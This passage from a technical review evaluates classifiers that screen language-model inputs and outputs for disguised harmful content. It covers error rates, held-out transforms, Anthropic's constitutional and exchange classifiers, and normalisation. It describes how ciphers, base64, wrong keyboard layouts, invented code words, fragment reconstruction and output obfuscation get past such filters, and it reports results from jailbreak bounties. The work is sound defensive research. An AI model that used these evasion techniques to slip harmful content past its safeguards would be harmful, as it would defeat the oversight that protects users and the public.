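| Russian in Latin letters | 28 | 8.1% | 5.7% to 11.5% |
| Inserted symbols | 34 | 9.9% | 7.1% to 13.5% |
| Replaced symbols | 42 | 12.2% | 9.1% to 16.0% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 43 | 12.5% | 9.4% to 16.4% |
| Random capitals | 47 | 13.6% | 10.4% to 17.6% |

The wrong layout is clearly harder for the classifier than plain text. The wrong layout and random capitals differ by only four texts, which is too few to rank one above the other. If each transform had its own separate sample, two rates near 12% would have to differ by about five percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The true gap would have to be about seven points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a true gap of 1.1 points with the same probability would take nearly 15,000 harmful texts per transform.

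The results for the wrong layout and Latin letters differ by 4.3 points, just short of the five-point mark. But the transforms share their seeds, so a sharper comparison can count only the texts missed in one form and caught in the other. Suppose the classifier missed 20 texts in both forms. It then missed 23 only in the wrong layout and 8 only in Latin letters, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If it missed only 5 in both, the split would be 38 to 23, and the probability would be about 7%. Both cases give the same totals, and Oblakov and colleagues have not released the test data, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

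Comparing many transforms also creates false discoveries. Eight transforms make 28 pairs, and at the 95% level, on average one or two would look different even if the classifier handled all eight transforms equally well.

These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of texts. The sample size for judging whether a classifier handles new transforms is the number of transforms tested. If it passes on five held-out transforms out of five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on new transforms runs from 57% to 100%, however many texts each test contained. That interval is valid only if the five are a random sample of the transforms people will use, but developers tend to choose ones that are easy to program.

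### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

In a fixed test, the developer chooses the texts before seeing any verdicts, and can then compare versions of a classifier on the same texts. An adaptive tester sees which messages the classifier blocks and uses that to choose the next disguise, as a determined user would.

The two methods can give very different numbers for the same classifier. If each disguised message has a 2% chance of getting through, a fixed test will give an FNR of about 2%, but a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one message through. A tester who learns from each result may need far fewer attempts. Fomin treats the two kinds of test as complementary and cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Neither the CIFR experiments nor the tests of HiveTraceGuard-Pro included adaptive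 attacks.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a continuing programme of adaptive testing in weekly cycles. Outside testers spend four days submitting prompts to an AI agent that sits behind the classifier, and the developers spend the next three retraining the classifier on the attacks that worked. An attack counts only if the agent responds harmfully, for instance by revealing a secret planted in its environment, so text that the agent cannot read does not count. The developers have not yet published results.

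The programme's rules require the underlying language to be English but permit encoded forms such as base64, leetspeak, ROT13, Unicode substitution and reversed text. The classifier was trained on all five. If testers use only these encodings, the programme will measure how well the classifier handles new uses of familiar encodings, but will provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Retraining on every successful attack also leaves none for testing whether the classifier generalises. Once a disguise is in the training data, catching it again shows only that the classifier has learned that disguise. A weekly fall in the testers' success rate would be hard to interpret too, because the testers change and may put in more or less effort. In each cycle, the developers could keep every example of some successful disguises out of training, along with harmless texts in the same form. That would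 give the next version a fixed test made from disguises that its developers did not choose.

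## Do classifiers catch disguises they were not trained on?

Classifiers catch some disguises that were missing from their training data, mostly ones that resemble a transform they were trained on or leave the text easy to read. There is little evidence that they generalize more broadly, because few developers have removed a transform from training and measured the result. Oblakov and colleagues did this with text typed in the wrong keyboard layout while building HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

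### A keyboard layout with and without training

With the English layout switched on, the Russian fern sentence, "Полей папоротник в пятницу", becomes `Gjktq gfgjhjnybr d gznybwe`.

Early in development, Oblakov and colleagues compared a version of the classifier trained on examples of text typed in the wrong keyboard layout with a version trained without them. The version trained on these examples missed 35.7% of harmful requests typed in the wrong layout, while the other missed 62.6%. The training data for the other version included different transforms, but the team concluded that the model had not generalised to the unseen mapping.

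The layout examples may have taught the classifier to read wrong-layout text, or simply to flag more of it. The comparison cannot show which, because there are no false positive rates for the two versions. The released classifier, a later build, flags 87.5% of harmful wrong-layout requests and 26.2% of harmless ones, so its decisions depend on more than how the text looks.

Removing the layout examples also lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts, from 0.836 to 0.735. That drop is surprisingly large, because the score covers all the transformed requests and the replies. If the test had the same composition as the published one, the classifier missed about 93 more harmful layout texts, out of roughly 7,300 texts in total, which would lower the score by only 0.01 or 0.02. Extra false alarms on layout text could explain more of the drop, but hardly all of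 it.

The layout examples may also have helped with other disguises, which would be evidence of transfer between transforms. Some other difference between the two versions is at least as likely an explanation, since Oblakov and colleagues describe their early comparisons as diagnostics on builds that were not identical.

The mismatch between the team's two layout tables, described earlier, is a second piece of evidence. The test's table leaves five Cyrillic letters (б, ж, х, ъ and ю) unchanged, while the first training table turned them into punctuation. On a standard keyboard, хлеб ("bread") becomes `[kt,`, but the test's table turns it into `хktб`. A build trained with the first table missed 67.5% of harmful layout requests in the test, while the released classifier, trained with the test's table, misses 12.5%.

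The five letters make up only about 4% of ordinary Russian text, and the fern sentence contains none of them, so a classifier that had learned the first table well should still have been able to decode most of the test. The result therefore doesn't show that five letters are enough to defeat a classifier that has memorised a mapping. The team also changed how often it sampled each transform, and the builds differed in other ways, so Oblakov and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence of the direction of the change, not as a controlled experiment.

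One result does suggest that the mapping mattered. Between the two builds, the team added more data designed to catch harmful text, but generated it with the old table. The score fell, and they abandoned that version.

The team fixed the mismatch by changing the training data to match the test. But on a standard keyboard, those five letters share their keys with punctuation marks, so the old training table was closer to what people actually type. The 12.5% miss rate is for the test's version of the transform, and the rate for Russian that people mistype in practice could be higher.

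### Three forms kept out of training

The table compares plain text with the three forms the team never used for augmentation. The rates are the published ones, and the intervals come from the formula in the previous section.

| Form of the harmful requests | Closest trained transform | FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Not applicable | 4.1% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| All lower case | Random capitals | 4.6% | 2.9% to 7.4% |
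| All capitals | Random capitals | 7.0% | 4.7% to 10.1% |
| Informal rewrite | None | 30.7% | 26.1% to 35.8% |

The results on the first two held-out forms, lower case and all capitals, can't show whether augmentation helped without a comparison to a classifier trained on no random capitals. The classifier missed fewer requests in all capitals than in random capitals (13.6%), although of the two, it had trained only on random capitals. But lower case and all capitals are both common in ordinary writing, so the base model had probably learned to read them before the safety training.

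The result for capitals may also come partly from the classifier flagging the capitals themselves, since it flags the same harmless requests about three times as often in all capitals as in plain text.

Informal rewriting changes a request's wording and tone but leaves the letters readable. The classifier missed three in ten of these requests, more than twice the rate for any trained transform in the test. A program that decodes text could not prevent these misses. A small model may not recognize enough slang, or it may associate harm with the more formal phrasing of its training examples. Rewriting can also soften a request until the label "harmful" no longer quite fits, so some of the misses may be reasonable.

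The classifier seems to have handled new topics better than this new style. A separate test set covers three topics that had no category of their own in the training data. When requests were written plainly, the classifier missed none of those about extremism, 9.1% of those about copyright infringement and 10.9% of those about military conflict. However, most of the harmful training examples have no category label, so some may well have covered these topics.

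### Can a larger model make up for missing examples?

A larger classifier has usually learned more from pretraining, so it might recognize disguises that a small one has to be trained on. Oblakov and colleagues compare two families of classifiers in several sizes, and the table adds two versions of Llama Guard. The rates for disguised requests combine eight forms of disguise, five of which were in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data.

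| Classifier | Parameters | Plain: FPR | Plain: FNR | Disguised: FPR | Disguised: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 4% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 3% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 3% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
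| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 2% | 43% | 8% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 7% | 38% | 24% | 16% |

Of the two error rates, only the false negative rate can be compared directly between plain and disguised text, because it comes from the same 345 harmful requests in both forms. The harmless requests chosen for disguising are harder to classify even in plain text, which accounts for some of the rise in false positives.

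On disguised text, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard misses slightly more harmful requests than HiveTraceGuard-Pro but raises far fewer false alarms, and its F1 score is higher (0.89 against 0.85). By that measure, a large model can do better than a small one trained on most of the transforms in the test. Within the Qwen3Guard family, though, disguising the requests raised the FNR of both the smallest and the largest version by about seven percentage points, although the largest had a lower FNR without disguises. In the YuFeng-XGuard family, the increase shrank with model size, from 19 points to 11.

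HiveTraceGuard-Pro does better than the other two classifiers of its size, but this may not be due to its obfuscated training examples. Subtracting the false positive rate from the share of harmful texts caught gives a rough measure of how well a classifier separates harmful texts from harmless ones. On disguised requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 74 points and the smallest Qwen3Guard scores 67. On plain requests, they score 93 and 79, so HiveTraceGuard-Pro's lead is twice as large. Training mainly on Russian, and on examples chosen by the same team, could account for much of that lead. Against the small YuFeng-XGuard, the lead grows slightly, from 8 points to 10.

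The Llama Guard figures show how misleading a single error rate can be. Disguising the requests cut Llama Guard 4's FNR from 38% to 16%, while its FPR rose from 7% to 24%. The FNR alone would suggest that the classifier handles disguised Russian better than ordinary Russian. The harder selection of harmless requests may explain some of the rise in FPR, but the most likely explanation for both changes is that the classifier flags odd-looking text more often, whether or not it is harmful.

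The results from Oblakov and colleagues don't settle whether model size can replace training on particular disguises, because the paper does not list the disguises in the other classifiers' training data. It notes only that those models' own reports include no results for obfuscated Russian. Qwen3Guard might have been trained on many disguised examples or none, so it can't serve as a control that lacks such training.

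The test also has limits. One company built it, and all of the text is Russian, so a larger model may score higher because it knows Russian better. The team broke down results by transform only for its own classifier, so an 8-billion-parameter model's strong average could hide a failure on the keyboard-layout transform. The 32-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier did fail on it, flagging 82.7% of harmless wrong-layout requests.

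Sharma and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on size. They trained classifiers on models of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of data, and compared the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. Larger classifiers consistently caught more. Among input classifiers, larger models also showed a smaller gap between familiar attacks and those built with techniques absent from training. The results are reported as curves, without rates for each disguise. They are good evidence that size helps with unfamiliar attacks in general, but not that it helps with encodings in particular.

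A classifier may also generalise better if it predicts a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" than if it produces a score from a newly added output layer. Predicting words is how the base model learned to produce text. Sharma and colleagues found that predicting a word worked better, especially for input classifiers. Oblakov and colleagues found the same on their Russian requests, where macro-F1 was 0.898 for the word and 0.822 for the new layer with the same training data.

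Sharma and colleagues suggest that predicting a word lets the classifier draw more fully on what the model learned in pretraining, while a new layer has to be trained from scratch and may overfit. If so, the choice between the two should matter for disguises the base model can already read, but neither team tested that separately.

### Anthropic's tests on unfamiliar attacks

Sharma and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on unfamiliar attacks, using classifiers trained to block information about chemical weapons. They placed an input and an output classifier around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attacked the system with ten forbidden questions. They generated the attacks by combining published jailbreaks, methods found by their own testers, and text transforms such as ciphers and translation. They kept only the attacks that drew a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so garbled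 prompts could not inflate the score.

Sharma and colleagues report that 86% of 10,000 of these prompts succeeded against the model alone, compared with 4.4% against the model with its classifiers. The improvement is large, but the test only partly measures generalisation, because some of its transforms overlap with the training data. The team therefore also assembled 5,681 attacks from techniques and transforms it had not used for augmentation. Some were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers.

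It is unclear how much of the headline result depends on these unfamiliar attacks. The paper reports that the classifiers blocked over 95% of "held-out" attempts, while Anthropic's summary gives that figure for the full set of 10,000. The description of the 5,681 attacks also omits how many used encodings. If most used new forms of role-play or rewording, the result would provide little evidence about ciphers. All the attacks target the same ten questions, so they amount to far fewer than 5,681 independent trials.

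A classifier could get a perfect score on unseen ciphers without understanding them, because the template around each input includes instructions to flag completely unintelligible conversations and any attempt to teach the model a cipher. The false alarm tests would not reveal this, since they consist of ordinary conversations and chemistry questions.

The test also scores the whole system, so an attack fails if the model refuses or either classifier blocks it. The transforms were new to the input classifier but not necessarily to the output classifier, which checks the reply. The 4.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often an input classifier misses an unfamiliar disguise.

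Tests in which people choose their own methods are a useful supplement because they aren't limited to a developer's list of transforms. In a two-month trial of an earlier prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten questions, and none found one. They tried encodings among many other methods, but the most successful reports relied mainly on harmless-sounding wording and on very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made almost any attack harder.

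Anthropic then opened a classifier-guarded version of Claude to the public for a week in February 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that ciphers and other encodings were among the methods that succeeded. Of the 339 participants who passed at least the first of eight questions, four passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers did not change during the week, so participants could keep adjusting their attempts to get past them.

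The public account does not list the encodings or compare them with the training data. They may have been new to the classifiers, or familiar but used in a way the training examples did not cover. The demonstration therefore shows that encodings could still get past the classifiers despite augmentation, but not what the augmentation missed.

### An earlier test with images

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google (2023) studied the same problem in image filters. People who post forbidden images sometimes cover them with patterns, tilt them or merge them with other pictures, so that a person can still recognise the content but the filter can't. The researchers simulated this by applying 22 kinds of alteration to ordinary photographs. They allowed 19 for training and reserved three for testing. They counted a classifier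 as correct on an image only if it recognised the subject under all three reserved alterations.

Even small models became accurate on the 19 alterations after training on them, but the improvement carried over only partly to the three reserved ones. A medium-sized model trained on all 19 did clearly worse on the reserved alterations than larger models of newer designs whose training included no altered images. The models also differed in pretraining data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It still suggests that a classifier's existing capabilities can matter more than training on many known disguises.

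Stimberg and colleagues also trained models on one alteration at a time and found that training on some alterations clearly helped with specific reserved ones. For example, training on halftone printing or shifted lines made models much better at recognising photographs under a reserved coloured pattern. When the team added alterations to the training set one by one, accuracy on the reserved alterations jumped whenever they added a relevant one, rather than rising steadily with the number added.

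That finding qualifies Sharma and colleagues' result that more kinds of transformation generally help. A longer list may help mainly because it is more likely to include a transformation similar to the next new one. If the same holds for text, adding ten more ciphers of a type already on the list would help less than adding one example of a missing type.

Combinations of familiar alterations were a separate problem. One reserved alteration, PerspectiveComposition, tilts a photograph and blends it with another. The training set contained each change separately, but training on either one alone brought only small improvements on the combination. A large, newer model trained on altered images improved considerably on the other two reserved alterations but not on this one. Text classifiers may have the same trouble with text encoded in ROT13 and then base64.

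The team tried four training methods designed to help models cope with unfamiliar data, three of which used a record of the alteration applied to each image. None significantly improved on ordinary training. Training on tiny, deliberately misleading changes to individual pixels made the models worse at recognising altered photographs. A general technique called MixUp, which trains the model on blends of two images, helped with all three reserved alterations, although the models that used it had not trained on any altered photographs.

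These image results are only partly comparable to text, because Stimberg and colleagues adjusted the alterations so that a person could still recognise nearly every photograph, and much of the original picture remained visible. The alterations are therefore more like homoglyphs or light character noise than base64, which leaves none of the original wording visible to a classifier. Classifiers should fail to generalise to encodings at least as often as to altered images, unless the model already learned to read those encodings in pretraining.

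### What recent text studies hold out

Stimberg and colleagues also trained models with a different training alteration left out each time, to see what each contributed. Leaving out the shifted lines clearly hurt performance on the coloured pattern, while other alterations compensated for leaving out one that imitates an artistic style. None of the text studies discussed here leaves out each transform in a full list in turn. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's layout experiment comes closest, but it leaves out only one transform.

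Other studies use "unseen" in a weaker sense. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 unsafe requests, first in plain text and then rewritten in three ways, including base64. The classifier blocked 72% of the plain requests and substantially fewer of the rewritten ones. The disguises therefore work against that classifier, but the test did not compare a version trained on some of them with a version trained on none. The classifier may have failed to generalise, or may have been unable to read base64 at all.

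*DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a larger test, which applied ten types of attack to 1,879 unsafe prompts to produce 18,790 new ones. Existing classifiers blocked a smaller share of the new prompts than of the originals. The larger set makes the average more reliable, but a drop in that average still does not show which of a classifier's abilities failed.

Some studies hold out a source of data instead. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trained classifiers on four collections of jailbreak prompts and tested them on five others with different phrasing and structure. This is a sensible test of unfamiliar writing, but the same transform can appear in several collections, so holding one out doesn't guarantee that its disguises are new. About 97% of the test prompts were jailbreaks, which left few harmless prompts for measuring false alarms. The study also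 tested the classifiers on a separate obfuscated data set, but it didn't hold out transforms one at a time.

### Training on attacks after they appear

If classifiers often miss new disguises, a developer can try to shorten the time that each disguise keeps working. Sharma and colleagues recommend this as an addition to their classifiers and cite *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). In that approach, once a few examples of a new attack appear, the developer uses a program to generate many variants of them and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier then has to generalise only from a few examples to others of the same kind, rather than to every possible disguise.

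For encoded text, the value of this depends on what counts as a variant. Suppose a developer finds one message in a Caesar cipher that shifts letters five places. The developer could put other requests into the same cipher, or could also use the other 24 keys and perhaps some related ciphers. The layout experiment suggests that the classifier needs examples of the particular mapping, while the image results suggest that examples of similar ones can help. Covering the similar ciphers as well takes little extra work, and including harmless examples of each variant would guard against the shortcut described earlier.

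Sharma and colleagues had a language model write new attacks in bulk from descriptions of known techniques, before anyone had used those attacks. Many of them failed to get an answer to the forbidden question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team then kept only attacks that worked and added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same topics.

The team used none of the generated attack data for the classifiers in the automated test, because preliminary experiments suggested that these harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy.

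Sharma and colleagues also trained a chat model itself to resist attacks that had succeeded, but the resistance did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code. The result is preliminary and concerns a model's own refusals, and a separate classifier might do better. Still, it is not safe to assume that training on a few observed attacks protects against more than their close variants.

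The approach also depends on noticing the attack. Sharma and colleagues suggest monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigating them. This should reveal people who try many disguises, since most of their attempts will fail. It works less well when the classifier cannot read a disguise and lets it through, because a user who succeeds on the first attempt never triggers an alert. To find such messages, an operator would have to search the traffic that the classifier had passed.

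## Is the problem different for classifiers that check the model's replies?

The danger of a disguised request depends on whether the guarded model can read it. With a disguised reply, the danger depends mainly on how well the model can write disguised text, because the reader is a person who can undo most common encodings with a free tool.

That ability varies. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of AI agents that are tricked into leaking secrets, reports that GPT-4o encoded a secret correctly every time in five of six schemes and failed every time in the sixth. Models seem to do worse when they have to disguise full answers to hard questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), the successor to Anthropic's first classifiers. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but when the researchers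 broke up the questions and had it disguise its answers, accuracy fell to 49% with one method and 32.3% with another. Both methods altered the request as well as the reply, so writing disguised answers may account for only part of the loss.

Poor writing may also make a disguised reply easier to detect. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. They suggest that the unfamiliar attacks led to weaker replies, which looked more suspicious.

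The model's mistakes matter for training data too. A program encodes a reply in base64 without errors, while the guarded model may drop or change a symbol. A developer who wants realistic examples would therefore need the guarded model to write some of them.

### Judging a reply before it is finished

Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so an output classifier usually has to judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues' classifier therefore updates its estimate of harm for the complete reply after each token. The training loss compares each estimate with the label of the whole reply.

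Once one estimate has passed the threshold, the system cannot take back its decision to stop the reply, so only the highest estimate so far matters. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only one position in the reply then receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues move towards it gradually:

score at token *t* = (1 − ω) · *p*ₜ + ω · max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the estimate at token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

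Using one label for a whole reply causes another difficulty. If two replies both begin "Here is the plan for Friday" and only one goes on to say something harmful, an ordinary loss pulls the score for the harmless shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this effect by giving the most weight to positions where the score is already high. They also average scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd token is less likely to stop a harmless reply. They developed both changes for a probe, but the difficulty affects any classifier that judges a reply as it appears.

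Disguising a reply can also change when its content arrives. Written backwards, the fern sentence is `.yadirF no nref eht retaW`, so the last word comes first. Base64 keeps the order but takes nearly four times as many tokens. A classifier may need more text before it can judge the reply, although the user has also received less of the content by then.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often their system stopped a reply too late. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks when it judged complete replies. They then took each reply that only the output classifier had blocked and cut it off at the token where the classifier's score passed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attacks, a language model judged the visible part already harmful. They do not report how many of those replies were disguised.

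The software around the classifier can also cause delays. During Anthropic's first trial with outside testers, a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field, until the team found the fault.

Sharma and colleagues used a classifier with an added output layer for replies because it made streaming simpler to implement, although having the classifier predict a word had worked better.

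### When the reply does not contain its own key

Suppose a user proposes a code for household chores in which "sing to" means "water", "the choir" means "the fern" and "in the third act" means "on Friday". The model then replies, "Sing to the choir in the third act." Another user could give the same words a different meaning.

| What the user's message sets up | What the reply means |
|---|---|
| No code | A stage direction |
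| The code for chores | Water the fern on Friday. |
| A different code | Call the plumber on Monday. |

A classifier that receives only the reply gets the same text in all three cases, so it has to give the same verdict. If one of the meanings were harmful, the classifier would be wrong in at least one case, however large or well trained it was. The best score it could give would be the share of such replies that are harmful, which is close to zero for a sentence that looks like a stage direction.

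Unlike a reply in the chore code, a base64 reply contains everything needed to recover the plain text. A program can try every key of a Caesar cipher. It can often use letter frequencies to decode a long reply in a shuffled alphabet, though a short one may have several solutions. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised replies, including those in base64, can be understood without the request. An output classifier that misses a base64 reply may need better training or a stronger base model, but neither would give it the key to the chore code.

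### How the 2025 system divided the work

Sharma and colleagues used the input classifier to handle this problem, through the rule against coded communication described earlier. In the example, the input classifier would block the message that proposes the code before the model replied. The output classifier would then mostly judge replies that make sense on their own.

Sharma and colleagues tested this arrangement on a random tenth of the queries from their first trial with outside testers. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. They report no figure for the output classifier alone, and the test used the prototype that refused about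 44% of ordinary traffic.

The rule against coded replies also catches harmless codes, such as the one for chores. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes a pair of example requests that a classifier can tell apart only by their subject. Both are for three paragraphs, one each in English, French and German, but the risky request is for the model's own instructions and the harmless one is for a product description. Judging by subject is fairer to harmless users, but it works only if the classifier can understand the request. Anthropic's rule can also cover codes that the classifier cannot follow.

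### Two weaknesses and a classifier that reads both sides

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the system with separate classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, a user splits harmful content into fragments that look harmless, and the model puts them back together. In output obfuscation, the model replies in disguised wording, such as metaphors or innocent names for dangerous materials. In both attacks, the request and the reply may each look acceptable when a classifier checks them separately.

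Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request. It first checks the request alone, as the input classifier did, and then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, while still taking the request into account. Reading the request again for every batch would take a lot of computation. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600. The exchange classifier avoids most of the repeated computation by storing its computations on the request and reusing them.

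An exchange classifier that receives the whole conversation should help with code words. If a user invents a code during a conversation, the guarded model has to learn the key from that conversation, so the classifier has the key too, although it may be too weak to apply it. This reasoning does not hold if the guarded model learned the code elsewhere, as in the fine-tuning attacks that the CIFR benchmark simulates.

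Cunningham and colleagues suggest a different reason why fragmented attacks often become detectable once the reply begins. The model tends to reassemble the fragments in a form that resembles the ciphers the researchers' input classifiers were trained to block.

They compared four systems by paying testers to look for universal jailbreaks. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much computing power each system uses relative to the older system.

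| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe with an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

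The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but the number of vulnerabilities was small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about 25% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result that favourable only about 4% of the time. But that comparison is less controlled, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

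Testers also needed more time to defeat the single exchange classifier. Only one method got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours. Four methods did so against the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come entirely from the added context. The older system checked replies with a smaller model, while the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 for both requests and replies. Larger classifiers generally catch more attacks, so some of the gain may come from size. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

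Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. That is encouraging, but other testers might have done better. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

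Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its public summary, Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But the paper's own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that is about a third. The summary also describes the 0.05% as a rate for harmless queries, whereas the paper reports it as a share of all production queries. Neither gives a separate rate for harmless exchanges that involve a code or an encoding.

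### Why character-level augmentation misses code words

Augmentation with ciphers and encodings cannot produce disguises like the chore code. Those transforms change only how the words are written, whereas replacing "the fern" with "the choir" produces ordinary English with a different literal meaning. A user can invent new replacements in every conversation, so training on one set does not cover the next. Metaphors and riddles may not follow any fixed rule.

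Label inheritance also fails if the classifier receives only the reply. Suppose a developer replaced the incriminating words in harmful replies with innocent ones and kept the label "harmful". An output classifier trained on these copies would learn to flag ordinary sentences, such as ones about choirs or third acts.

The label can still be correct for the whole exchange, because the request supplies the key. A program could therefore take both harmful and harmless exchanges, replace words in each reply, and add the key to the request. It could also reverse the replacements to check the result. Metaphors would be harder, because a language model would have to write them and no program could check exactly whether they preserved the meaning.

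Cunningham and colleagues do not describe training of this kind. They generated data by the same general method as Sharma and colleagues, and found that their ordinary input classifiers worked well as exchange classifiers without special training. Any gains from the exchange classifier therefore probably came from the added context or the larger model, rather than from new kinds of disguised replies in the training data.

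### What tests on replies have found

Sharma and colleagues augmented replies as well as requests, but they do not report what the altered replies contributed. The only direct comparison is from early in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's development, when Oblakov and colleagues compared a build trained on obfuscated requests and replies with one trained without the obfuscated replies. The build trained without them did worse on seven of eight sets of transformed harmless text and caught no more of the transformed harmful text.

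This suggests that developers should not drop transformed replies from the training data without testing the effect. But it does not show that the replies helped the classifier judge other replies. All the transformed texts in the published tests are requests, and the same was probably true in this comparison. The transformed replies may have helped only by providing more examples of harmless text under each transformation. Oblakov and colleagues do not report how large the differences were, and they limit the finding to that one round of development.

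Their results suggest that replies are hard to check even when they aren't disguised. They gave each classifier ordinary replies without the requests that prompted them. All 15 classifiers in their main comparison missed a larger share of harmful Russian replies than of harmful plain requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 16% of the replies and 5% of the requests, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 26% and 8%. This may be partly because the classifiers couldn't see the requests, but the test contained only 61 harmful replies, and these may simply have been harder to classify.

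False alarm rates varied even more. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 4.3% of the harmless replies in its main Russian test but 56% (40 of 71) in the set the team had held back until the end. Those replies came from conversations in which the user had tried to manipulate the model, and many continued a role-play. The classifier flagged 22 of 40 harmless refusals. Oblakov and colleagues think the replies' unusual style is a plausible cause. If so, a request can change the style of a harmless reply enough to cause a false alarm, even when the reply uses no code or encoding.

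*The Framing Gap* tests a guard on encoded replies, but the guard is a program that searches an agent's output for a known secret, not a trained classifier. The first version searched only for the secret in plain form and missed encoded copies. The second decoded the output before searching and stopped every encoding it was designed to handle. Finding a known string is much easier than judging an unfamiliar reply.

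## When is it better to decode, filter or read the model's internal state?

Instead of training the classifier on every disguise, a developer can decode the text before classifying it, use a filter to flag text that looks encoded, or use a probe to read the guarded model's internal state as it processes the message. Each method handles some disguises that augmentation handles badly, but each has its own false alarms and other drawbacks.

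### Undoing the disguise first

Normalisation works best on transforms that follow a public rule and need no key. Suppose a user sends a reminder with a Cyrillic letter in "Remind", an invisible character inside "me", "today" in fullwidth letters, and the fern sentence in base64. In the table, ‹ZW› marks the invisible character.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Message received | `Rеmind m‹ZW›e ｔｏｄａｙ: V2F0ZXIgdGhlIGZlcm4gb24gRnJpZGF5Lg==` |
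| Delete known invisible characters | `Rеmind me ｔｏｄａｙ: V2F0ZXIgdGhlIGZlcm4gb24gRnJpZGF5Lg==` |
| Replace styled letters with plain ones | `Rеmind me today: V2F0ZXIgdGhlIGZlcm4gb24gRnJpZGF5Lg==` |
| Replace lookalikes in words that mix alphabets | `Remind me today: V2F0ZXIgdGhlIGZlcm4gb24gRnJpZGF5Lg==` |
| Find and decode base64 | `Remind me today: Water the fern on Friday.` |

NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, replaces variants of a character with the ordinary form, so it turns the styled letters into plain ones. It leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter rather than a variant. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking transcription software, explains that no normalisation form merges such lookalikes, so the tool needs a separate lookup table.

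Base64 is harder to find than to decode. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a small prompt classifier, gives a formula that matches any four consecutive characters from the base64 alphabet. Taken literally, it would flag the word "fern". A program can avoid most such errors by requiring a longer run of characters and checking that the decoded result is readable. "Fern" would fail the second check because it decodes to three bytes that are not valid text.

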